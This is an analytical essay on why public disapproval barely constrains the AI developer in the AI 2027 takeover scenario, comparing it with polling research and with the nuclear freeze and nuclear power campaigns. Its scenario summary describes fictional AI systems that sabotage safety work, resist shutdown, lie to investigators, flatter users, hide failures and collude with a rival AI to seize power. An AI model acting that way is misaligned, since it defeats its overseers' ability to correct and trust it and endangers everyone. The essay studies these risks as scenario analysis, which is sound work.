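# Why public disapproval fails to stop AI developers in AI takeover scenarios, 2024–2026

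## What the scenarios are and how they were written

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over the future against the wishes of their developers and everyone else. Most writing on the subject is general argument, but a narrative takeover scenario tells a dated story. It begins in the present, moves forward one or a few months at a time, and gives figures for a company's computing power, the speed of its research, and the number of people who disapprove of it. Readers can dispute the events of a particular month, whereas it is hard to find a specific point to dispute in the general claim that AI might one day escape control.

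The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which a new nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published on 3 April 2025 as its first major release. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student who specialised in forecasting the supply of AI chips; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' drafts. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

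### The plot and its terms

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that represents whichever firm leads the field, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research, so each model (Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on) helps to build the next. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, which heightens the sense of an arms race. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and has goals its makers never intended. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and an insider leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The public is already hostile to AI, and the leak causes an outcry. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to decide what OpenBrain should do. In October the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has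 a different ending for each result. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins the government's trust and makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AI that results from the deal kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop using Agent-4. OpenBrain shuts it down and starts again with models whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, but a very small number of them hold most of that control.

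Agent-4 is *misaligned*, meaning its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. Developers cannot write goals directly into a neural network, so OpenBrain drafts a document of rules and principles and trains its models to follow it. But most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow checkable area the graders cannot tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. As a result, Agent-4's goals are, roughly, to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Agent-3 is also misaligned, but more mildly. It flatters its users and covers up its failures, but it does not plot against the company.

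The public hears of all this late because OpenBrain relies on *internal deployment*, the use of an AI system inside the company before or without any public release. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house from January 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues limit knowledge of its full abilities to 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 government officials and an unspecified number of Chinese spies. OpenBrain has agreed to show its models to the British government's AI safety institute before deployment, but it applies the agreement only to external deployment, so the institute learns nothing. The public gets a weaker, cheaper relative of Agent-3 in July and first hears of Agent-4 from the leaked memo.

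Events also move very fast because the plot depends on an *intelligence explosion*, meaning very rapid AI progress that comes from AI systems doing the AI research. *AI 2027* measures the speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes a week and a half of ordinary research progress in one week. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September, when OpenBrain makes about a year's progress every week. It covers only improvements in algorithms, which the scenario assumes are about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which does not speed up, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast.

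*Net approval* is the percentage of people who approve of something minus the percentage who disapprove. When OpenBrain releases its cheap model in July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of the company, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure, so its net approval is −35. Net approval doesn't show how many people are undecided. It would also be −35 if 10% approved, 45% disapproved and 45% were unsure, though far fewer people would have made up their minds.

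The other measure is a regular Gallup poll that asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. Respondents supply their own answers, so the poll shows how much an issue matters to them compared with other issues. Someone who strongly dislikes AI companies may still answer "inflation". In the story, 20% of Americans name AI in October 2027, after the leak, and AI tops the list for the first time.

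By both measures, the public is hostile and paying attention, yet in the race ending OpenBrain continues. Why does such a hostile public change so little in the story, and would a real public in the same position achieve any more?

### How the authors wrote it

The fullest account of how *AI 2027* was written is Lifland's, in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research. He wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and the work took roughly another nine months. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative, while Dean did the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his blog post announcing the scenario, that he began volunteering part-time in October 2024. He spent much less time on it than anyone else, but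 Lifland thought he probably contributed a great deal to its success by making it engaging to read.

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time. The group started from the present day, wrote the first period (up to mid-2025), asked "what would happen next", wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the result and began again, many times over. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. In the web edition, they tell readers that their "goal is predictive accuracy" and that the story is not a recommendation. They also call the task impossible and compare it to predicting the course of a third world war that breaks out in 2027.

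The drafts drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. (AI Futures Project's *About Us* gives slightly different figures, with "more than a dozen" exercises for the scenario, over 30 in all, and hundreds of reviewers.) A tabletop exercise is a role-playing game of the kind that armies use for planning. This one takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Play starts in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen the model. The project chose that date because it considered it the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, the games diverge. Most end with superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every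 cognitive task. In some the AI does what people intended and in others it does not. Cyberattacks always happen, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games end in world war.

The project's summary of those games covers governments, companies and AI systems, but not voters. The project also published background forecasts on computing power, timelines, the speed of progress after automation, security and the goals AIs might have, but none on public opinion. The reviewers it singles out are experts in AI governance and technical AI work, dozens of each. The main evidence for Kokotajlo's skill at this kind of writing is his earlier scenario, from August 2021. The AI Futures Project credits it with predicting the rise of chain-of-thought reasoning (models working through a problem in written steps), the practice of spending more computation when a model answers, American controls on chip exports,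 and training runs costing $100 million. Those are impressive predictions, all made more than a year before ChatGPT, but they are weak evidence of whether he can predict how voters will react. The −35 and the 20% look like informed guesses, and they rest on much less work than the numbers for chips.

The team used even the better-supported numbers in different ways. Lifland told the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, that they finished much of the computing forecast early and used it directly in the story. For the AI's goals, they listed hypotheses and chose the most likely, though he remembered giving it a probability of only 10% or 20%. The timeline forecasts came late, when moving the plot by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, so they mainly explained reasoning the team had already used.

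A *modal scenario* is a story built by choosing the most likely next step at each point, and *AI 2027* comes close to being one. Such a story can be improbable as a whole even if every step is plausible. For example, if a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11% (0.8¹⁰).

Lifland pointed out that a scenario built by choosing the likeliest event at each step comes out too normal. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, a writer using this method will never include it. Yet over the 30 months between the scenario's publication and the October 2027 vote, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Lifland said the team had tried to allow for this and probably did not go far enough, but that each strange event they added would give critics something to attack.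 The method also tends to leave out political surprises, such as a general strike or a President who changes sides overnight, which may partly explain why the story's institutions withstand public anger so easily.

The date in the title has caused similar confusion. A note added to AI 2027 in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been its authors' modal (single most likely) year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at all intellectual work. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were later. This is because AGI could take a very long time but cannot arrive in the past, so the possible dates extend further after the most likely year than before it. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at publication and about 2030 at the time of the interview.

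The pace within the story is just as uncertain. The AI Futures Project thought that progress from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses every human at everything could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story, where it takes all of 2027. At the slow end, it would take until the end of 2031, with a presidential election and a midterm in between. The story has no national election between January 2027, when this progress begins, and the October vote.

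The authors finished the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the October vote and wrote the path from there that they thought most likely to keep humans in control. The AI Futures Project warned that this second branch was not a roadmap, although its members do think slowing down is better than racing. Lifland told Filan that they included it to show what success might look like and where the paths diverge, and to keep readers from thinking the team was more certain of doom than it was. The team had also tried to write a hopeful ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months of extra time, but had trouble making one realistic.

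The public has the most influence in this second, more hopeful branch. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the committee votes to slow down because of "immense public pressure" and its members' own fears of misalignment. The same leaked memo and backlash precede the vote to race on in the other branch. Both votes are 6–4, so the results differ by two people changing sides. Public anger can help to move those two votes in the slowdown branch, but it does not in the branch that Kokotajlo and colleagues found more plausible.

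## How public disapproval becomes a constraint

Disliking a company takes no effort, and a poll that records the dislike does not oblige anyone to act. Before disapproval can restrict what a company does, people must care about the issue more than the other issues that influence their vote, which political scientists call *salience*. They must also demand something definite from someone with the power to grant it, such as a regulator, a court or a legislature that controls the money, all while there is still time to change the decision. The public has *democratic leverage* when it makes a company or government act differently from how it otherwise would.

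All of these conditions must hold for public disapproval to constrain a developer. *AI 2027* gives figures for only two: disapproval (a net approval of −35) and salience (20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem). Neither figure measures what those people want. Someone who disapproves of OpenBrain might want the government to shut it down, nationalise it, tax it to support people who have lost their jobs, or help it beat China more safely. A committee could satisfy several of these people without slowing the research.

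The public's leverage is hard to measure because a government that does what most people want may have been planning to do it anyway.

### How often policy follows opinion

The simplest studies count how often policy matches the majority's view. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated support in each American state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, education and health care. States were more likely to have a policy when more of their people supported it, but policy matched the majority's view only half the time. Both findings can be true if, for example, a policy becomes likely only once 70% of people support it. Opinion then matters a great deal, but majorities of 55% or 60% still usually lose.

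Matsusaka (2024) compared 4,094 legislators' votes on 32 laws with majority opinion in their districts. The laws came from nine states where voters can force a ballot on whether to keep a law. Legislators sided with the majority 66% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had voted at random.

Neither count separates legislators who followed the public from those who simply agreed with it. The best-known attempt to separate them is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which covers 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked Americans whether they favoured or opposed between 1981 and 2002. For each change, Gilens and Page estimated support among people on median incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile (about $146,000 a year per household in 2012 dollars), whom they used to represent economic elites. They also counted the powerful interest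 groups on each side and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

The views of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted policy when Gilens and Page modeled them separately. When they put all three into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficients for the affluent and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. With the other two groups neutral, a proposal had roughly a 30% chance of adoption whether few average citizens supported it or many did. The chance was 18% when one in five affluent citizens supported a proposal and 45% when four in five did.

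They also estimated that business groups had nearly twice as much total influence as mass-membership groups such as unions, mainly because about twice as many business groups took part in each dispute. Group for group, the two were about equally influential.

In *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien challenged the headline result by re-examining the same 1,779 questions. They found that majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on 89.6% of them. On the remaining 185, the rich got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle 87 times (47%), a gap small enough to be due to chance. However, the government adopted 37% of the policy changes that only the rich favoured, compared with 26% of those that only the middle favoured.

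Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), argued that disagreement between middle-income and rich people often makes no difference to policy. In one of his hypothetical examples, 72% of middle-income people and 60% of the rich want more school funding, while 52% and 40% want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by 12 points on both policies, but both put school funding first, so a politician who listened only to the rich would still serve the middle's priorities. The real data resembled this example. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, objected that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), replied that this result came from 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

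In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) criticized the method. In his earlier work, Gilens ran a key test only on the questions where income groups differed by more than 10 points. Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which rich and poor had equal influence, applied that filter, and got almost no influence for the poor and three times the true influence for the rich. The model in Gilens and Page's article does not use the filter, but its results depend heavily on a correction for measurement error that Enns thinks is almost certainly too large. When he treated the public as a single body, its coefficient (2.95) was close to that of interest groups (2.66).

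This pooled result cannot show whether politicians listen mainly to the rich, because it combines the views of the rich with everyone else's, and Enns accepts this limit. The limit matters less for the AI scenarios because, with 60% of the country against OpenBrain, the public's opponents are more likely to be companies and security officials than the rich. Enns agrees with Gilens and Page that organised interests influence policy.

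All sides also agree that American government is slow to change anything. Gilens and Page found that narrow majorities in favour of a change got it about 30% of the time, and majorities of 80% only about 43% of the time. Enns found that even the most popular proposals almost never had a better than even chance of being adopted. In Branham and colleagues' figures, 67 of the 87 disputes that the middle class won were over proposals that it opposed and that failed. The public is much better at preventing changes than at obtaining them, so its influence over a company depends a lot on whether the company needs permission to act. If a company can train and run a new model without permission, people who want it to stop need a change in policy, and the odds are against them. If the company needs a licence first, its opponents only have to keep the government from granting one.

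### Opinion that cools as policy moves

Public demand also changes once a government starts to meet it. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, modelled demand for more of a policy as the gap between the amount people want and the amount they have:

R = P* − P

Here R is the demand for more, P* is the level the public prefers and P is the current level. If people want regulation at level 8 and have it at level 3, demand is 5. If the government moves to level 6, demand drops to 2, although people still have less than they want. R rises when P* does, for example after an accident.

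Wlezien tested the model on American budgets from 1977 to 1991. He measured demand for spending as the percentage of people who thought the country was spending too little minus the percentage who thought it was spending too much. Other things equal, each 1% real increase in defence appropriations lowered demand for defence spending by about 2.7 points, while growing dislike of the Soviet Union raised it. His estimate of the effect of appropriations is rough because he had only 15 yearly observations for defence, but it barely changed when he left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases.

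People responded much less to social spending than to defence spending. They did not react detectably to changes in the separate budgets for cities, education, the environment or health. They did react to changes in welfare spending and in total social spending, but the effect of the total was about a fifteenth of the effect for defence. Wlezien suggested that people heard less about these budgets.

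A government can remove much of the pressure behind a public campaign to restrain a company by adopting a measure that falls well short of what the campaign asked for. People also cannot react to what they have not heard about, so internal deployment, as in *AI 2027*, prevents a public reaction.

Governments also respond to opinion, though unevenly. Soroka and Wlezien (2012), in *Adding Issues and Institutions*, describe an issue as salient when people care about it and hold opinions on it strong enough to shape which party they support. In *Degrees of Democracy*, their book on three Western democracies, they found that salient issues are more likely to get a policy response. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a study of seven health and immigration questions in the American states, reports that states were more likely to match policy to opinion when the majority was large.

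If both parties want to win a race with China, a voter who is angry about AI has no party to switch to, however much the issue matters to them. Even if 20% of Americans named AI in a Gallup poll, four in five would still name something else.

### The nuclear freeze

Two American campaigns against nuclear technology had far more than disapproval behind them, but neither put a complete end to building and using it. Opponents can also win changes to the rules a technology's owners must follow, where they may build it, or its price, and the two campaigns did better at this.

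The freeze movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. It grew quickly in the early 1980s. The National Academies attribute this growth partly to the Reagan administration's talk of fighting and surviving a nuclear war, its much larger defence budget, its delay in opening arms talks, and the simple language of the freeze proposal. On 10 March 1982 supporters introduced identical freeze resolutions in the Senate and the House. According to Hewitt and Lawson, about 750,000 people rallied for a freeze in New York's Central Park that year. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* records that campaigners also put non-binding freeze questions on ballots in ten states and 37 cities and counties, reaching 30% of American voters.

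The nuclear freeze movement had disapproval, salience and a demand that fitted into one sentence, but it lacked the power to get a freeze. Only the President could negotiate with Moscow, and Ronald Reagan opposed a freeze. The House first rejected an immediate freeze by two votes. In May 1983 it passed a resolution by 278 to 149, but NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* describes the text as non-binding, with an amendment under which any freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time. Reagan rejected even this version in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), and promised to keep pressing for reductions in negotiations. The resolution then failed in the Republican Senate.

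Reagan had already made a counter-offer on 9 May 1982, two months after the freeze resolutions reached Congress, when he proposed talks to cut ballistic missile warheads by at least a third (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Many senators preferred something closer to his approach. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* counted 61 Senate sponsors for a rival resolution from Henry Jackson and John Warner, which left room for new American missiles in Europe. From the spring of 1982, the White House also ran an interdepartmental group to counter the campaign's influence on public opinion, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*. Reagan offered people who feared the arms race a different remedy that let him keep building weapons in the meantime, which is roughly what the thermostat model predicts.

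The movement's clearest win came from Congress's control of the budget. In December 1982, nine months after the resolutions were introduced, Congress refused Reagan the money to start making the MX missile at once. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, wrote that no modern president had previously lost a vote on a major weapons appropriation. They also pointed out that Congress had only held up the money, not voted the programme down. The refusal worked because a president cannot spend money that Congress withholds.

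It is harder to say whether the movement deserves credit for the later arms treaties. Waging Nonviolence's sympathetic *Framing matters* (2012) credits it with creating the conditions for Reagan to start negotiating. But Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* dates the first effects of public protest to early 1981, when West European leaders were pressing Washington to resume talks on missiles in Europe. The American freeze resolutions came a year later, so the early pressure was through allied governments. After a new Soviet leadership changed what Moscow would accept, the two countries signed a treaty on those missiles in 1987 and the first treaty to cut long-range weapons in 1991. The freeze movement probably helped get Reagan to negotiate sooner, and may have softened his position. It did not get a freeze, and both countries kept building nuclear weapons while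 they negotiated.

### Nuclear power and Three Mile Island

American reactor orders had collapsed before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. This doesn't fit well with the common account that the accident frightened the public and the public ended nuclear construction. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Hultman and Koomey (2013) write that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

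Much of the early decline had economic causes. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly, and the cost of a reactor had more than doubled, partly through inflation. Public concern also added to the cost. Time attributed some of the increase to tighter regulation, and reported that safety and environmental worries had stretched the average building time from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. A utility borrows to build a plant and earns nothing from it until it runs, so each extra year adds interest. Opponents who could not persuade Congress to ban reactors could still delay a plant and make it more expensive by going to court or to a state body that had to certify it.

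Two nuclear plants show how far this could go. Lanouette reports in *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* that Shoreham in New York took 12 years and $4.2 billion to finish, and Diablo Canyon in California took 17 years and $5.6 billion. Diablo Canyon then produced power for decades, but Shoreham never entered commercial service. The county and the state refused to take part in an evacuation plan for Shoreham, and its owner eventually agreed to close the finished reactor.

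By 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered. Power Magazine's *The Big Picture* lists low demand forecasts, trouble with financing, state certification, competition from coal and the public reaction to the Three Mile Island accident among the causes. Sixty percent of the cancellations came after the accident, but the industry already had serious financial problems, so the timing does not prove that the accident caused them. Public opposition more likely hastened a decline that had begun for economic reasons, mainly by raising the price of reactors.

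Existing reactors mostly kept running after the Three Mile Island accident. Nuclear plants supplied about 12% of American electricity around the time of the accident and about a fifth by the early 1990s, as utilities finished plants they had already begun. Even Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, Unit 1, restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, according to Physics Today. It stayed shut for six years because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed every reactor, could keep one switched off without a new law. The quickest response in either campaign thus came from a body that already had its powers before the accident. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the White House has to create the Oversight Committee after the leak.

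Delay helped the opponents of nuclear power because a half-built reactor does not improve during a lawsuit, but OpenBrain's models would keep improving. At its September 2027 speed, OpenBrain would make more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months, the time between the freeze resolutions and Reagan's counter-offer.

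## What the public does in AI 2027 and what it changes

In *AI 2027*, about a year passes between the first large protest against AI and the committee's vote on Agent-4. Officials react to most of what the public does in that year and in the months after it, but they seldom do what people asked for. These are the public's main appearances up to the treaty of July 2028, as the AI Futures Project tells them:

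| Date in the story | What people do or think | Official response | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | None | Nothing |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain's net approval is −35 | None | Nothing |
| August 2027 | Net approval falls towards −40 | Job training, unemployment insurance, talk of the stock market | Workers get some help; the race continues |
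| October 2027 | A leaked memo causes a backlash; 20% name AI as the top problem | Subpoenas from Congress; a new Oversight Committee | Officials share the decision on Agent-4 |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain's employees protest | The White House drops a plan to replace the CEO | The CEO stays |
| October 2027, race ending | The backlash continues | The committee votes 6–4 to continue | OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes |
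| October 2027, slowdown ending | The backlash continues | The committee votes 6–4 to slow down | OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, then shuts it down |
| November 2027, race ending | Most Americans favour talks with China | The President refuses | Nothing |
| After the vote, slowdown ending | AI tops Gallup's list of problems | Congress votes relief payments | Displaced workers get money |
| March 2028, slowdown ending | Most people want AI to stop; net approval is about −20 | The Vice President changes his message | Development continues |
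| July 2028, slowdown ending | The public favours a deal with China | Both governments agree to a treaty | The arms buildup slows |

### Before the leak

The 10,000-person protest in Washington comes around the time OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1. AI is creating some jobs, and the stock market rises 30% in 2026, but the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil and many people fear that the next models will take their jobs too. AI 2027 describes no response to the protest, and the Department of Defense quietly starts buying more from OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research. Officials had little reason to worry about a crowd of that size. The 1982 rally for a nuclear freeze in Central Park was about 75 times as large, and it did not get a freeze.

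The public has no part in the next important decision. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Department of Defense because it wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, "basically the only actor that can stop them now". Someone in the government raises the possibility of nationalising the company. The President defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders who argue against it, and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. The people who protested about their jobs a few months earlier do not know what Agent-2 can do.

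By July, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, most of the public sees AI as a plot by big technology companies to take their jobs, though one American in ten considers an AI a close friend. OpenBrain's American rivals also want to slow it down, but their push for immediate regulation fails because the President already supports OpenBrain. Anyone who wants to slow the company has to win over the President first. The rivals have lobbyists and a specific demand, so the usual weaknesses of public opinion cannot fully explain why nobody slows OpenBrain that summer.

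The White House knows in August that AI is deeply unpopular, but it believes that America will lose catastrophically to China unless it keeps developing more capable models. So it offers the public job training and unemployment insurance and points to a historic stock market boom. Then it tightens export restrictions on chips, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees to catch a spy, and draws up a plan to take rival companies' datacenters and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead is in danger.

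Most of the public's complaint is about jobs, and unemployment insurance helps programmers who have lost theirs. In the terms of the thermostat model, though, the government has increased support for workers and left the pace of AI development alone, so people who want slower development are no closer to getting it. The AI Futures Project does not say whether the August measures made OpenBrain less unpopular.

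### The leak and the Oversight Committee

In September, the argument about Agent-4 is still private. The safety team asks OpenBrain to stop using the model until the team can run more tests, and to have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In August, government officials and OpenBrain had agreed on an emergency shutdown system for any datacenter where they detected something suspicious, but nobody uses it.

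The leak in October takes the decision away from OpenBrain, but it might easily not have happened. OpenBrain first had to catch Agent-4, and the AI Futures Project thinks it very plausible that a model this capable would get away with its scheming. An insider then had to leak the memo, although in May OpenBrain had sidelined or fired employees who sympathised with AI safety, for fear of leaks.

Besides the sabotage, the *New York Times* article cites evaluations showing that Agent-4 has extreme ability with biological weapons, is good at persuasion and could do most white-collar jobs. The article therefore alarms people with quite different worries. Chinese and Russian bots, which have spent years trying to turn Americans against AI, add to the backlash. It is unclear how large the backlash would have been without them.

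Technology companies and intelligence agencies insist that AGI is inevitable and that America has to get there first. Congress does not accept this and subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. A subpoena can force people to testify or hand over documents, but it cannot stop a research project, and until the committee votes there is no bill to stop one. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AGI and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join them, with no visible effect on Washington.

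The White House acts faster than Congress, partly because it does not need a new law. It creates the Oversight Committee by amending a contract it has had with OpenBrain since 2026. The public is only partly responsible for this. Officials were nervous before the leak because AI had surprised them repeatedly over the past year. They worry about misalignment, lost jobs, and one private company having so much power. The leak probably sped up a tightening of control that some of them already wanted.

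Even so, the new committee lets the safety researchers argue their case to a body that includes government members, whereas OpenBrain's leaders had been deciding what to do about Agent-4 among themselves. The White House tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control but that the government has now established the oversight it needed. Many of the people who were angry wanted someone to stop the AI, but the White House reassures them before the committee has decided anything.

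The only protest that succeeds that month comes from OpenBrain's own employees. The White House considers replacing the CEO with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after they protest intensely. Their leverage probably comes from their work, since in June OpenBrain's research would have slowed by half without its human researchers. The public has nothing comparable to withhold. The employees' success also helps the case for continuing, because the CEO they protect then proposes a plan that would let OpenBrain carry on at almost full speed.

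### Two votes of 6–4

The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the project depends on a model that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it seriously risks an AI takeover. Other researchers and some executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They say a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The CEO pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues.

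In the AI Futures Project's account, neither side mentions voters in its arguments. Public pressure can affect the vote only through members' own sense of how a decision would hurt them, and the CEO's compromise makes voting to continue less risky. A member who fears the public can vote for the compromise and still claim to have acted on the warnings.

In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and OpenBrain officially says it is adding safety measures. In practice, the company changes the document that sets out the model's rules and retrains the model slightly. The warning signs go away, but the underlying problem remains. The safety team keeps writing urgent memos, which the company ignores.

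In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to "slow down and reassess", which the AI Futures Project attributes to public pressure and the members' own fears. The two endings share every event up to the vote, so public opinion alone cannot ensure a slowdown or explain why the committee slows down in only one of them.

Public pressure may still influence the committee's decision. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the ten members decides independently and has a 40% chance of voting to slow down. The chance of at least six votes for a slowdown is then about 17%. If public pressure raises each member's chance to 60%, the chance of a slowdown rises to about 63%. The pressure would make a slowdown nearly four times as likely, but the committee would still fail to reach six votes more than a third of the time. A reader who saw only one of those failures might conclude that the public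 had no influence.

Real committee members would not vote independently, because executives of the same company tend to share interests and officials who serve the same President share a boss. The AI Futures Project does not give the exact balance, but it describes "several government employees" alongside company leadership. If fewer than six of the ten members work for the government, a slowdown needs the vote of at least one executive. Public anger is likely to weigh more on officials, whose party faces an election in 2028, than on executives. The last vote or two may therefore depend more on members' private fears of misalignment than on public pressure, though public pressure could give frightened members a respectable reason to act on those fears.

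The vote to slow down does not shut down Agent-4. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that half a million copies of the model had used to coordinate, which forces them to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it about five times the expertise it had before. The enlarged team questions isolated copies about their past research and catches them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain's leaders have enough evidence to shut the model down only after this questioning. The AI Futures Project says in a note that the evidence would be far more than enough for most people.

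If public pressure changed even one or two votes, it gave researchers the time in which they found the proof. Nothing else the public does in the story has as large an effect.

### The offer from China

A month after the vote to race, China's General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. DeepCent is three months behind, and he fears that America could use advanced AI to overthrow his government. Chinese safety researchers have also persuaded him that misalignment is a real danger. Most Americans support negotiating.

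OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop while it is winning. He agrees with them, and the race continues.

In this scene the public wants something definite, and the President could start talks without a new law or committee. But like the nuclear freeze campaigners, Americans who want an agreement depend on a President who prefers to stay ahead. AI 2027 does not say how strongly people feel about the talks, and it describes no protest or vote in Congress on the Chinese offer, so majority support for negotiating may be broad but shallow. The scene takes place a year before the next presidential election, and in the slowdown ending the Vice President runs in that election. If the same is true in the race ending, the President will not have to face the voters over turning down the offer.

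China had also made overtures in August, before the leak, and American diplomats had ignored them. The backlash therefore neither created the chance of a deal nor made the President more willing to take one. In the race ending, no election follows, and the story moves straight to an AI-run economy in which the public is largely content.

### What a slowdown gives the public

In the other ending, the President and the CEO announce that they are taking safety very seriously, but this calms no one. Some people want AI shut down completely, while others want to race faster. Some ask the government to save them, and others blame it for the whole problem. Activists talk about a universal basic income and open-source AI. AI now tops Gallup's list, although the share of people who name it is the same as before the vote.

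Congress responds by approving a few payments for displaced workers, similar to the COVID stimulus cheques. The payments are a natural choice when constituents cannot agree on what is wrong, because people who want AI banned and people who want it faster can both accept money for those who have lost their jobs.

The vote to slow down sets OpenBrain's AI capabilities back only about three months. OpenBrain spends October building Safer-1, a model that reasons in readable English but speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By January 2028 its successor, Safer-2, roughly matches the October version of Agent-4, and in February Safer-3 speeds up research 200 times. The delay gives the public a safer kind of AI, which is a major benefit, but AI is soon advancing faster than ever even though many people want it to stop.

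OpenBrain also becomes more powerful. The slowdown has erased most of its lead over DeepCent. In November, a month after the backlash against OpenBrain, the President responds by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, raising its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. The leaders of those companies get places in the merged project, and the Oversight Committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, among them the President.

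In early 2028, job losses accelerate and populists on both the left and the right demand stricter controls. Meanwhile, the President asks Safer-3 for advice. It sets out three strategies: hold back and fall behind China, race for a decisive advantage, or make a deal. He chooses to race.

The Super Tuesday primaries in March are the first major national vote in the story after the leak. AI is the first thing on the public's mind, and most people want it to stop. The Vice President campaigns on the administration's record of preventing OpenBrain from creating a dangerous superintelligence, not on its record of pushing AI forward. The next month OpenBrain, now under a committee that includes the President, finishes Safer-4, a superintelligence. The Vice President could argue that Safer-4 is not dangerous, but the alignment researchers disagree about whether it is safe, and some beg for more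 time.

All the candidates promise to support people who lose their jobs, be tough on OpenBrain's leaders, and combine safety with winning the race against China. Many legislators had called stopping AI their top priority in October, but five months later no candidate offers to stop it. Voters who want it stopped can punish the administration, but they cannot elect anyone who would stop it.

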